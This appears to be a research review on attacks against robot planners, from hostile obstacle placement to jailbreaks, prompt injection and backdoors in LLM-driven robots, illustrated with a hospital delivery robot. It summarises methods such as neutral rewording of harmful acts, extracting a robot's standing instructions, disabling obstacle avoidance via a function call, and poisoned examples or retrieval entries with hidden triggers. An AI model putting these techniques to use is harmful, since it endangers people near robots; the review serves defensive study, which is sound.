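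The researchers fitted a statistical model to the observed turns and used it to search for positions likely to cause large turns. This search was slow, so in the main experiments the attacker used a quicker rule based on the target's recent movements. The two methods chose similar positions.

Sharp turns are an imperfect measure of conditioning, because a robot also turns sharply to avoid an obstacle straight ahead when the problem is easy to solve. Vemprala and Kapoor recorded the condition number itself in one planner, and it occasionally rose very high during attacks. These measurements support their explanation for some of the replanning steps, but they don't show that conditioning caused most of the failures.

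The experiments tested two planners for small drones, Loco and Fast. Loco used the BFGS optimiser. Fast used either L-BFGS, a version that needs less memory, or SLSQP, which solves a series of simpler problems with constraints. Each planner ran with its default weights and with "conservative" weights, which penalised collisions more heavily. The target drone had to cross a map, replanning at every step while the attacker moved.

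On a sparse map with few obstacles, the attacker increased the number of iterations, but the target rarely hit anything because it had plenty of room. On a dense map it often crashed. These are the results of 100 trials in each condition:

| Planner and solver | Weights | Success without attacker | Success with attacker | Hit the map | Hit the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
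| Loco, BFGS | Conservative | 99% | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Conservative | 100% | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% | 82% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Conservative | 100% | 44% | 48% | 8% |

The last two columns describe trials with the attacker present. The target nearly always crashed into a fixed obstacle and seldom touched the attacker, so an investigator who looked only at the crash site might blame the planner. With 100 trials, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The differences between the three solvers with conservative weights may therefore be due to chance, but the attacker's effect is far too large to be explained by chance.

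The conservative weights penalise collisions more heavily, which usually makes the cost function steeper near obstacles and so tends to raise the condition number. If slow convergence had caused most of the crashes, these weights might have led to more of them, but the target crashed much less often. Vemprala and Kapoor themselves attribute the frequent failures on the dense map to a hard problem that forced the optimisers into local minima. The fall from 98% to 10% is therefore good evidence that hostile placement works, but weaker evidence that it works through conditioning.

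For comparison, Vemprala and Kapoor let the second robot move in a random straight line across the dense map. The target reached its goal in 90% of 100 trials, although they do not state which planner or weights they used. A robot on a random line may spend most of its time far from the target, whereas the attacker follows the target. A fairer comparison would have kept the second robot as close to the target as the attacker was, but chosen its positions at random.

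Another test partly answers this objection. When Vemprala and Kapoor made the attacker keep its distance, the target's optimiser still needed about as many iterations as it did without that constraint. The test had only 10 trials and measured iterations rather than crashes.

In another experiment, the attacker could ram the target. The attacker hit the target in 77% of trials, and the target hit the map in another 21%, leaving the target with a success rate of 2%. Ramming is more effective than careful positioning, but the attacker loses its own robot.

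The experiments gave the attacker some advantages it might not have in a hospital. Both robots had the same map and knew each other's state exactly. The target moved at constant speed, and the attacker could not move faster than the target. The simulation ignored the robots' orientation and did not model a drone's dynamics exactly. A visitor could learn the corridor layout by walking around, but would have to estimate robot A's position and speed by watching it.

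The simulated target also followed whatever path its planner returned. A real robot might have a safety filter, a low-level component that overrides any motion command that would exceed a physical limit. Such a filter could stop the robot before it hit a wall, so the crash rates describe planners with no further protection.

### Physical obstacles, blind spots and false maps

*Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi, Du and Brandão, 2024) examined two attacks, which Szvoren, Liu and colleagues summarise in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025). In a planner-failure attack, small changes to the surroundings prevent the planner from finding a valid path. In a blindspot attack, an object sits where the robot's sensors can't see it, so the planner returns a path that looks clear on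 its map but runs into the object. According to the summary, small changes raised failure rates to as much as 95% and collision rates to 90%.

To prevent a blindspot attack, the planner has to treat hidden space as possibly occupied, for instance by making robot A slow down before a blind corner. A faster or better-conditioned optimiser would not prevent the attack, because the problem it solves omits this possibility.

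In *Occluding the Solution Space*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) repeated the planner-failure attack on a simulated seven-joint robot arm as a baseline for their own method. With five added boxes, the planners still succeeded in 40% to 75% of runs, depending on the scene and planner. The arm could finish anywhere within a goal region, which gave it more possible solutions than an exact target position would. These results suggest that 95% is a poor estimate of how often the attack would work elsewhere.

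The paper's own attack places boxes in the parts of the workspace that the arm is most likely to pass through. It needs the arm's geometry and a view of the scene, but it doesn't query the planner. Five boxes, each 5 centimetres wide, reduced the success rate to zero for all three planners in all three scenes, with 500 runs for each combination of planner and scene. With five boxes placed at random, success rates were 73% to 99%.

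RRT, PRM\* and BKPIECE build a path by sampling possible arm positions, so they don't depend on the Hessian of a cost. This matters because Vemprala and Kapoor had suggested that designers could resist their attack by avoiding iterative optimisation, for example by choosing from a library of ready-made motions or using a neural network. A planner that doesn't optimise iteratively would avoid slow convergence, but it would still have to find a way around obstacles an attacker placed.

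Tang and colleagues also tested neural networks by placing boxes in front of robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0.5. With one random box, the models succeeded in 46% and 59% of runs, respectively. Three carefully placed boxes reduced these rates to 0% and 14%.

The sampling planners had one attempt and five seconds to find a path. Tang and colleagues describe the zero rates as "complete occlusion", but a planner can run out of time even when a path exists. Either failure may have the same result for a hospital with a fixed deadline, but more computing time could help only if a path exists. If the boxes block every path, someone needs to move them.

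When they failed, the sampling planners usually reported that they had found no path, whereas the vision-language-action models often slowed near a box, drifted into it and then swung back and forth or got stuck. Tang and colleagues also tried the attack on a physical arm controlled by a conventional planner. With three or five boxes, the planner repeatedly ran out of time and the arm stopped safely. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work on a real arm but not how reliably.

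Szvoren and colleagues studied an attacker who adds one false obstacle to the robot's cost map, the grid that marks which areas the planner should avoid. The attacker does this with malicious software or by intercepting data on its way to the planner. The robot then behaves as if a real object were in its way. The attacker aims to delay the robot without blocking it completely, because a short detour is less likely to attract attention.

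One study tested a false-obstacle attack on A\*, a method that searches a grid for an efficient route. A simulated wheeled robot travelled to 23 destinations in a warehouse, and the false obstacle lengthened its journeys by an average of 36%, or about 18 seconds. The attack software had to find a good position for the obstacle while the robot was moving, and in 8.7% of cases it placed the obstacle too late or in a poor position.

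Szvoren and colleagues then tested a real four-legged robot on three small maps, running it three times on each map under attack and three times without. The delay averaged 10 seconds in a tunnel and was almost 10% of the journey time on a map with a T-shaped wall. There was hardly any delay on a map with a single turn. Their statement that delays were "even more pronounced" in the real-world tests than in simulation can only be true of the tunnel. A hospital with only one corridor between the pharmacy and Ward 3 would be more like the tunnel than a hospital with several routes would.

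Robot A might detect a false obstacle by comparing the map with its own laser readings, unless the attacker has altered those too. This check would not help if the obstacle were a real trolley.

### Predicting where others will go

A planner needs to predict where a moving obstacle will be over the next few seconds, so an attacker can interfere with that prediction instead of the obstacle's current position. Most research on this concerns self-driving cars. *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu et al., 2025) explains that these cars rely on the predicted paths of nearby vehicles to decide how to drive, and that earlier attacks usually manipulate the recorded past movement of one vehicle so that the model predicts the wrong future path.

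*AdvDO* (2022) reports that such an attack increased prediction error by more than 50% on general measures and by 37% on measures that reflect the effect on planning. In simulation, it could also make a car leave the road or hit another vehicle. These driving results are more informative than the prediction error alone, because a larger error may not cause a crash if the planner has left enough space. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from manipulated examples, reduced the effect.

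Attackers may need less inside knowledge than the early studies assumed. The attack in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) makes a model predict a path the attacker chooses, but the attacker must know the model's full structure. In *DTP-Attack* (2026), Li, Yan and colleagues identify this requirement as a limit of existing methods and propose an attack that uses only the model's decisions. The attacking vehicle may not have to move, either. Yu and colleagues tested their attack on 50 recorded driving scenes in which the attacking vehicle was parked by the roadside.

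Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, found errors in the information planners receive about their surroundings that made two driving planners fail in simulated city and motorway scenes. Their search did not use the planners' internal workings. Similar errors did not cause failure, so random testing could easily miss the harmful ones.

### Time limits, hostile placements and fallbacks

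To judge whether an attacker could exploit a planner, engineers need to know the longest it might take to produce a plan. Suppose a robot replans every 0.2 seconds and each optimiser step takes a millisecond. A plan that takes 5 steps is ready in 5 milliseconds, but one that takes 230 steps is 30 milliseconds late. Average solve times can hide such cases. In one of Vemprala and Kapoor's trials, Loco needed more iterations than its attack-free maximum in 40% of replanning steps, and Fast did so in 30%, so both would have repeatedly exceeded time limits based on those maximums.

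Engineers can limit the number of iterations to guarantee that the optimiser stops on time, but the path it returns may still be unusable. They therefore need to record separately how often the planner misses its deadline and how often it returns a path through an obstacle.

Tests should place obstacles where an attacker would. For a known building, engineers could copy Vemprala and Kapoor's grid test by putting a trolley in each cell of the floor plan and recording the solve time, the condition number and whether the path is safe. A floor with 1,000 cells needs 1,000 tests for one trolley but 499,500 for two, so with two trolleys it is more practical to search for harmful positions than to test every pair.

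Testing with randomly placed obstacles can make a planner look safer than it is. In one of Tang and colleagues' scenes, PRM\* succeeded in 99% of runs with five randomly placed boxes, but in none when their method chose the positions. The method takes about 21 minutes to analyse an arm once, then just over a second to choose positions for each new task. They suggest using it to find weaknesses before an attacker does. But if the search finds no harmful placement, one may still exist.

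If the tests show poor conditioning, engineers can change the cost function, for example by penalising departures from the previous trajectory. In the two-variable example with κ = 100, a penalty that adds 10 to both curvatures changes them from 1 and 100 to 11 and 110. The condition number falls to 10, and gradient descent needs about 23 steps instead of 230. However, the penalty also makes the robot's plan change more slowly when a real obstacle appears, and the optimiser can still settle in a local minimum.

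With any solver, the robot needs a safe fallback for when no acceptable plan arrives in time. It can't just continue along its old path, because the attacker may have moved an obstacle onto it. A better design ends every trajectory with a section where the robot brakes to a halt. The software checks this section before the robot starts to move, and the robot follows it if the next plan is late. A drone might hover instead.

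To certify the fallback, engineers must prove that it works for every obstacle movement within a stated limit. Suppose robot A travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It takes 1.2 seconds to stop, moving 0.2 metres during the missed planning cycle and 0.5 metres while braking. In that time, a trolley coming towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres. The robot therefore needs at least 2.5 metres of clear space ahead, plus a margin for sensor error. If it can only see 1 metre past a corner, it must approach more slowly.

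The proof fails if the trolley moves faster than the limit or the sensors do not detect it. It also does not rule out a collision caused by somebody pushing a trolley into a stationary robot. Vemprala and Kapoor planned to study how their attack affects planners with hard constraints or certified safety, but their 2020 experiments did not include any such planners.

A fallback that prevents collisions still lets an attacker delay the delivery. The attacker could keep robot A waiting in the corridor with the antibiotic by moving the trolley each time the robot replans. Robot A should therefore report repeated missed deadlines to the dispatcher, which can choose another corridor or send a member of staff to collect the box.

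## Language models become planners, and commands become an attack route (2022–2025)

Moving a trolley into the corridor can change robot A's path but not its destination, Ward 3. Once a language model turns sentences into plans, anyone who can type or speak to the robot may be able to change the destination too. How much a hostile command can change depends on what the designers let the model produce, which may be a choice from a list, a program or a formal description of the goal.

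### Skills, code and formal goals

SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, combines a language model with a fixed list of skills that the robot has already learned. The language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a useful next step. A separate learned function estimates the chance that the robot can complete the skill in its current situation. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, then repeats the calculation:

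score = P(useful next step | instruction) × P(success | current state)

Suppose robot A is at the pharmacy shelf with an empty tray. The model gives "collect box 12" a probability of 0.7, "hand over box 12" 0.2 and "collect box 21" 0.1. The robot has a 90% chance of picking up either box but can't hand over a box it isn't carrying, so multiplying the model's probabilities by the chances of success gives scores of 0.63, 0 and 0.09. A hostile command can raise the model's probability for "collect box 21", but it can't add a skill to the list or give an impossible one a good score. Huang and colleagues describe SayCan as a way to align a robot's plans with its physical capabilities, and the success estimate does only that. Box 21 is as easy to pick up as box 12, so the estimate doesn't protect against delivering the wrong drug.

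Code as Policies, also from Google in 2022, has the language model write a short Python program that calls functions for seeing and moving. Programs can contain loops, conditions and arithmetic, so the robot can follow instructions such as "go round the bed twice, keeping half a metre away". A hostile command can change those numbers and conditions too. The designers can still restrict which functions the program may call, but if they allow one that switches off obstacle detection, a hostile command can use it.

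LLM+P, published in 2023, gives the language model a narrower job. An engineer describes the available actions in a formal language, including each action's preconditions and effects. The language model translates the request into a starting state and a goal, and a classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that connects them. A sound planner returns only plans that meet every action's preconditions and achieve the goal. If the engineer's rules require the robot to scan a box before leaving the pharmacy, the planner cannot leave out the scan, however the command is worded.

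But if a misleading command makes the language model write "box 12 is in Ward 5" as the goal, a sound planner returns a correct plan for delivering the antibiotic to Ward 5. Soundness guarantees only that the plan solves the problem the planner received, which the attacker has changed. When the language model also writes the starting state, an attacker could change that too, for example with a command claiming that somebody has already scanned the box. The hospital could prevent both attacks by making "hand over" depend on the pharmacy's record of which ward needs which box, and by loading that record and the scan log directly from the database. The planner would then find no plan that delivers the box to Ward 5.

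### Sensitivity to rewording

Early evidence that wording could disrupt a robot came from instructions with no hostile content. In *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested VIMA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm from a mix of text and images. They assumed an attacker who could rephrase the instruction without knowing how the model worked. They measured how often the arm completed each of four tasks, using 150 scenarios per task.

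Four kinds of rewording reduced the success rate by about 19 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely by task. On a simple pick-and-place task, success fell from 98.7% to between 66.0% and 76.7%. On a task where the arm had to pick up objects in order and then put them back, it fell from 48.0% to between 8.7% and 16.0%. On a task where the arm swept objects into an area, it fell only from 94.7% to about 89%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the sequence of steps, since one missed step ruins an ordered task. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task only about 60% of the time.

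Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning of the instructions. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to check whether each new instruction still carried the same information. On the pick-and-place task, 79% of the simple rephrasings passed this check, compared with only 13% of those that replaced adjectives and 9% of those that replaced nouns. An arm that picks up the wrong object after an adjective or noun is replaced may be following the new instruction correctly. The simple rephrasings are therefore the better evidence, and they still lowered performance on that task by 22 percentage points.

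A robot that ignores changes in wording may still be insecure. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) reports that robot policies tested on a later benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, stayed as accurate when instructions were paraphrased or replaced with nonsense, because the policies repeated memorised movements. It also cites a multilingual study in which training on seven phrasings per task roughly halved sensitivity to phrasing.

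### EIRAD and the attacker's chosen step

An attacker gains more by controlling what a plan contains than by disrupting it at random. In *Exploring the Robustness of Decision-Level Through Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Embodied Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a set of 1,000 test cases, called EIRAD, from 100 images of simulated rooms. In 500 cases, the attacker wanted any plan unrelated to the user's request. In the other 500, the attacker wanted the plan to include a particular task, which was harmful in 50 cases and irrelevant in 450.

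The attacker had white-box access to three open models: TaPA and Otter, which had received extra training for tasks like these, and Llama-2-7b-chat, a general chat model. The attacker added text to the user's instruction and used the model's internal calculations to adjust that text until the output changed as desired. An attack counted as successful if at least one step of the plan was similar enough in meaning to the attacker's task. People then judged whether each successful attack had produced a plan that would work in the room, but no real or simulated robot carried out the plans.

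| Model | Irrelevant task in plan | Harmful task in plan | Harmful plans judged executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaPA | 72% | 22% | 72% |
| Otter | 95% | 86% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 97% | 92% | 78% |

The last column covers only the successful attacks. Of 50 harmful tasks, about 8 produced a plan judged executable with TaPA, and about 36 did with each of the other models. The proportions in the column are high partly because the test used only target tasks whose objects were already in the room. When the attacker only wanted an unrelated plan, people judged fewer than half of the successful results executable.

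Liu and colleagues also tried AutoDAN, an existing jailbreak for chatbots, but it never got the attacker's chosen task into a plan. They explain that AutoDAN gets a model past its refusals but does little to control what it answers. An attacker already benefits when a chatbot starts explaining something forbidden, but needs a robot to plan particular actions on particular objects.

### Hostile orders to a navigation robot

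A hospital visitor could more easily type an order at a ward terminal than get white-box access. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters text through the command channel rather than placing it on a sign or in a document. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems*, tested this on a simulated wheeled robot whose one task was to find and approach a red can in a room with obstacles. GPT-4o received the human instruction, a camera image and a picture made from laser distance readings, and returned the next movement.

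The attacker controlled the human instruction. Some injected orders were plainly dangerous, while others sounded reasonable but conflicted with the task, such as an order to avoid the object the robot was supposed to find. When asked whether it was under attack, the model without a defence detected 19% to 33% of the dangerous orders, depending on how frequent the attacks were, and none of the reasonable-sounding ones.

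The defence was a warning that the instruction might come from an attacker and a request to analyse each input before deciding on a movement. With it, the model detected 21% to 40% of the dangerous orders and 13% to 54% of the others. Its alarms were usually correct, but in most conditions it missed more attacks than it detected.

The study reports a mission score, not an attack success rate. A completed trial counts as 1, and a trial that ends in a timeout or an accident receives a penalty based on the number of steps taken. Without the defence, the score fell from 0.5 to 0.13 as dangerous orders became more frequent. Because the score combines delays with collisions, a hospital can't use it to work out how often an attack would be dangerous.

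The main result, an overall improvement of 30.8%, is even harder to interpret. It averages relative gains in detection and mission score, then subtracts the increases in computation and response time. The formula divides each gain by the score without the defense. That score was zero for detecting orders that changed the goal, so the gain for those attacks is undefined. With the defense, average response time reached 9.3 seconds in one condition, and at that rate the robot could receive only about ten commands in a 100-second trial.

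The robot also checked each planned movement against the laser readings and rejected it if an obstacle was too close. This check can stop an order to drive into a wall, but it can't detect that the robot is turning away from the can, since turning away is a safe movement.

### BadRobot and the refusal that changes nothing

A robot's planner often returns a spoken reply for the user and a list of actions for the controller in the same output. The controller reads only the actions, so a refusal in the reply, which is normally enough to make a chatbot's response safe, doesn't stop the robot. If a robot says that it can't take a patient's medicine but its action list contains "collect box 12", it still goes to the shelf.

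Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *BADROBOT* that planners based on several language models can refuse a harmful request in words while still outputting the commands to carry it out. In their example, GPT-3.5-turbo declines to attack a person with a knife but still outputs the movement command. They suggest that safety training relies mostly on ordinary language, so models learn to recognise a harmful sentence better than a harmful function call.

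The attackers in their study could only speak to the robot like any other user. The three variants of the attack presented the request as role play, pressed the model to complete its action output, or described the harmful act in neutral terms. The researchers wrote 277 harmful requests, covering categories such as physical harm, privacy, fraud and sabotage, and counted an attack as successful if the model output the malicious action. These are the average rates:

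| Model | Direct request | Role play | Pressing for the action | Neutral description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| Yi-vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |

Direct requests deserve as much attention as attacks. When asked directly, GPT-4-turbo produced the harmful action in 79% of sabotage cases, 24% of physical-harm cases and 1% of pornography cases. Pornography is a familiar subject in chatbot safety training, while sabotage often involves ordinary actions on ordinary objects, whose harm depends on the circumstances.

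Zhang and colleagues also tested existing robot planners in simulators, including Code as Policies. For Code as Policies, they added a person and a knife to the simulated table and issued 10 harmful requests. Compared with asking directly, the attacks raised the success rate by an average of 60 percentage points.

The BadRobot researchers ran 35 tests of each attack on real robot arms, with GPT-4-turbo as the planner. The arm carried out the malicious command in 68.57% of tests on average, compared with 22.85% for direct requests. This average is close to the rates for action output alone, whereas in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* about half of the corrupted plans failed during execution. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. The arm's actions came from a fixed set it could perform, and the researchers acknowledge that a harmful result depends on the right objects being within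 reach. Their rate comes from a prepared scene and would probably be lower in a room not arranged for the attack.

### RoboPAIR and robots that carried out the request

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested attacks on three systems, with a different level of attacker access to each. Dolphins is a self-driving language model with public weights. The Jackal is a wheeled robot that used GPT-4o as its planner in the tests, and the attacker knew the design but couldn't alter the motor controllers. The Go2 is a commercial robot dog that takes voice commands and apparently used GPT-3.5.

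The RoboPAIR attack, adapted from the chatbot jailbreak PAIR, uses one language model to revise a request repeatedly while others score the response and check that the robot can run it. The tests covered seven harmful tasks for each system, with five trials per task. The driving tasks included hitting pedestrians and ignoring a red light. Tasks for the other two robots included blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden area and colliding with a person.

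| System | Access | What counted as success | Direct request | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | White-box | A plan for the dangerous manoeuvre | 5 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | Gray-box | The robot executed actions that served the request | 1 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | Black-box | The robot physically performed the requested action | 3 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

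RoboPAIR's success rate is 100% in all three rows, but a success means something different in each. Dolphins wrote plans about short video clips, and no car moved. With the Jackal, the action could be an answer, such as naming the place where a bomb would do the most damage. The Go2 is the strongest demonstration of the three because it moved, but walking to a spot and sitting down is harmless without a bomb on its back. The trials also covered only seven tasks per system, with five attempts at each, and attempts at the same task are likely to have similar results. They show that these robots were easy to manipulate, but they don't establish a general success rate for harmful requests.

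To prepare the "black-box" attack on the Go2, Robey and colleagues first prompted the robot to reveal the manufacturer's standing instructions to its language model. They used these to develop the attack on a computer, then read the resulting commands to the robot through its phone app. An attacker could therefore do most of the work away from the robot and would need only a few minutes of access to the voice channel.

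A much simpler attack worked nearly as well. After the robot refused a harmful request, the researchers asked for the same movements but left out most of the details that showed their purpose. This succeeded in 35 of 35 trials with Dolphins, 32 with the Jackal and 34 with the Go2. Robey and colleagues question whether automated jailbreaks are necessary against such robots, and conclude that the robots are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs".

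The Go2 also shows how a fixed list of functions can fail. Its language model could call 24 functions for movement and related tasks, and an attacker couldn't add any. But every harmful task in the study was possible with some combination of them. One function turned off obstacle avoidance, and once the researchers had called it with a command, the robot would collide with anything in its path. The manufacturer could have prevented this particular attack by leaving that function off the list, regardless of which commands the language model would follow.

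### Plans that a robot cannot run

Besides refusals accompanied by a working action, BadRobot found that a model might agree to a harmful request but produce nothing the robot could use. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts that people had used on chatbots and tried them on their robot planner with GPT-4-turbo. The five types of prompt had average success rates of 1% to 14%, compared with 25% for asking directly. The prompts often got the model to agree, but they also drew it away from its role as a robot controller, so it produced threatening speeches instead of commands.

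PAIR had similar trouble on the Jackal, where it succeeded in 5 of 35 trials. The model often answered PAIR's requests with explanations or stories, and when it did write commands, it sometimes called functions that didn't exist. Adding examples of robot actions and a check on the commands raised the number of successes to 35.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *POEX*, tested existing jailbreaks on 20 language models to see how they affect robot planning. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), they found that many plans looked harmful but failed because of invented functions, logical errors or movements the robot's joints couldn't make. Their own attack adds text to the request and uses a separate model to judge whether the resulting plan would work.

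*POEX* used 136 harmful instructions in experiments with a robot arm and in simulators. The researchers separately measured how often the model complied and how often the resulting policy (the robot's sequence of actions) succeeded. Attacks developed on one model could also work on others, so an attacker without access to a hospital's planner might prepare an attack on a different model.

Huang and colleagues argue that methods such as RoboPAIR and POEX are limited in practice because they need considerable computing power and access to the target. The Go2 experiment partly weakens this objection, since the researchers did the heavy computation elsewhere and RoboPAIR used no more than ten rounds of revision. The objection is stronger for a robot whose maker keeps the standing instructions secret and limits how many commands a stranger can give.

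The failures that POEX identified offer only temporary protection. An attack may fail today because the planner invents a function, but suppliers are working to remove such mistakes so that robots can do useful jobs. A planner that writes better delivery plans will probably also write better harmful plans if it accepts the request.

### Harm that depends on the scene

The simple attack in Robey and colleagues' study worked because the remaining words described ordinary movements. Whether such an order is dangerous depends on who is in the robot's way, so training on the sentence alone cannot teach a model when to refuse it. Chatbot safety training can rely more on the text, since instructions for making a weapon are objectionable in any setting.

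A request can also be harmful because of facts the camera doesn't show. If a visitor asks robot B to wait beside a door on Ward 3, the planner needs a map to know whether the robot might block a fire exit. If the visitor asks for box 12 to go to Ward 5, the planner needs the prescription record to check the request. Hakki Sevil, a robotics researcher at the University of West Florida who took no part in the RoboPAIR study, says in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that advanced language models lack a real understanding of context and consequences. He argues that models would be harder to jailbreak if they were more aware of the situation and the user's broader intent, and that people should oversee robots in sensitive places until such models exist.

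*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a test that pairs each image with a harmful goal and an acceptable one, both possible in the scene shown. For a gripper near a person's hand, for example, the harmful goal is to keep closing, and the acceptable one is to stop when it detects the hand. The test covers 18 categories of harm, drawn from industrial robot standards, accident reports and other sources, with five pairs of goals in each. It also uses 500 images from existing robot and driving datasets. A planner that refuses everything scores well on security but badly on usefulness, a weakness that attack success rates alone would not show.

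### A retest on a newer model

The 2024 results come from language models that suppliers have since replaced. *RoboJailBench* retested some of the attacks on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model for robot reasoning. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, RoboPAIR succeeded 81.11% of the time on the 90 pairs that Yeke and colleagues wrote themselves. RoboPAIR's success rate fell to 31.11% with RoboGuard, a component that checks plans against safety rules. But BadRobot's technique of describing a harmful act in neutral terms still succeeded 94.44% of the time with RoboGuard.

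These figures measure how often the model accepted a harmful goal, so they can't be compared directly with the Go2's physical actions or the arm's 68.57%. They do show that newer models haven't made the 2024 attacks obsolete. The household test in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* did measure execution, and its jailbreak achieved the attacker's goal much less often than it corrupted the plan. Getting a model to agree to a harmful plan is therefore still easier than getting the plan completed, at least in simulation.

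### Improving the planner's own judgement

Many defences put a separate check after the planner, but there is also a good case for improving the planner's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour follows human values and intentions. The planner receives the whole instruction, while a motion controller may receive only coordinates. The planner can refuse before the robot moves, and it might recognise a harm that nobody thought to include in a checker's rules.

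The choice of language model affects how often a robot planner obeys harmful requests or proposes forbidden actions. In the BadRobot tests, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o were almost equally likely to obey a direct harmful request, but role play succeeded 83% of the time with GPT-4-turbo and 45% with GPT-4o. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also describes ROSClaw, a system that checks proposed robot actions against safety limits. Its developers found that some language models proposed forbidden actions up to 4.8 times as often as others.

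Training would have to cover the action output as well as the spoken reply. A planner that refuses should return an empty action list, and training could penalise any other result. Matched pairs like those in *RoboJailBench* could teach it to distinguish a harmful action from a similar acceptable one in the same scene. Robey and colleagues also recommend adapting the instruction hierarchy, which trains models to prioritise the system operator's rules over a user's request. In the hospital, a rule against entering the isolation room would then override a visitor's order to go there.

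An experiment in the BadRobot paper suggests that this will be difficult. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 after extra training on experience from a virtual environment, which was meant to help it predict the consequences of its actions. The success rate fell from 60% to 49% for neutrally worded requests, but rose from 40% to 46% for role play and from 36% to 38% for pressing for the action. The experiment tested only one small model, and the training aimed to improve its knowledge of the physical world rather than its refusals, so it is weak evidence against safety training designed for robots. It does show that developers need to repeat every attack after each round of training.

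The researchers also tried using software to compare the meaning of the model's reply with the meaning of its actions, to catch when the model refused in words but still issued a harmful command. This reduced the success rate of attacks that pressed for the action from 36% to 21%, but the rate for neutrally worded requests fell only from 60% to 58%. With neutral requests, the model agrees to do something and then does it, so there is no mismatch to detect.

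Alignment also can't establish who is entitled to give an order. A pharmacist might legitimately send "Take box 12 to Ward 5" to correct a delivery, or a visitor might send it to divert the antibiotic, and the words and the corridor would look the same either way. The hospital has to verify the sender and check the prescription before the planner acts on the request.

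## Attacks through training data, memory and surroundings (2024–2026)

Even if a hospital confirms that a nurse sent an order and that it matches the prescription, robot A may take the antibiotic to the wrong place. Somebody else prepared the planner's training data, and the planner may also use stored notes, corridor signs and a map. An attacker who controls one of these can redirect the robot without changing the nurse's command.

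### Poisoned examples

Developers often show a language model a few worked examples before each request. Each example pairs an instruction with a program that carries it out, and the model writes its own program in the same style. This method, called in-context learning, leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) hid a backdoor in the examples.

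The backdoor has two triggers. When a command contains a certain everyday word, the model writes a program that calls the attacker's function. This function has a harmless-sounding name and usually does what the name suggests, but it also checks the camera image for a particular object and, if the object is there, makes the robot do what the attacker wants. In the hospital, the nurse could type the word by chance, and robot A would behave normally until it passed the object, which the attacker had left in the corridor.

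The attack can work without the exact trigger word. In tests on a small wheeled robot, misspellings of one trigger word worked 83% of the time on average. Two related words that never appeared in the poisoned examples worked 75% and 85% of the time.

The researchers also tested the attack in simulators, with GPT-3.5-turbo writing the programs. With both triggers present, a household robot performed the attacker's action in 82.5% of cases and a robot arm in 83.3%. On a closed road, a real autonomous vehicle hit a cardboard box in 8 of 10 runs with the visual trigger and in none without it. In the other two runs, the camera failed to recognise the trigger because of its distance and angle. Eight hits in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 97%, but the difference between runs with and without the trigger is hard to explain by chance.

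The attack requires substantial access. In the main tests, the attacker had poisoned half of the examples. The attacker also had to get the function onto the robot, for instance through a software update. A hospital that wrote its own examples and functions would block this version of the attack.

Reviewing the model's programs would not be enough. Five Python developers inspected 20 programs that called the malicious function and flagged none, because the visible code was correct. When they could also read the function itself, they detected 65% of the backdoors, after an average of 15.4 minutes each. A filter for suspicious words caught 2 of 20 poisoned commands, and a code scanner caught 5% of the programs. Adding eight clean examples reduced the attack success rate on an image-reasoning task only from 95.2% to 80.6%.

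### Backdoors in the planner itself

An attacker can also train the behaviour into a model's weights. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, assumed an attacker who fine-tunes a general language model on robot tasks and publishes it for anyone to download. People adopt the model because it does those tasks well. The paper's framework, BALD, has three ways to trigger the hidden behaviour.

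A word trigger is a rare phrase in the request, and the attacker needs access to the running system to insert it. A scenario trigger is a situation in the world, such as an object at the roadside, so the attacker only has to arrange the scene.

A knowledge trigger works through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the robot searches a database for entries that resemble its current situation and adds them to the request. The attacker writes an entry that is accurate but contains the trigger phrase. In the hospital, the entry might give sound advice for when a bed blocks the east lift. A reviewer who checked its facts would approve it, and it would have no effect until robot A encountered a blocked lift.

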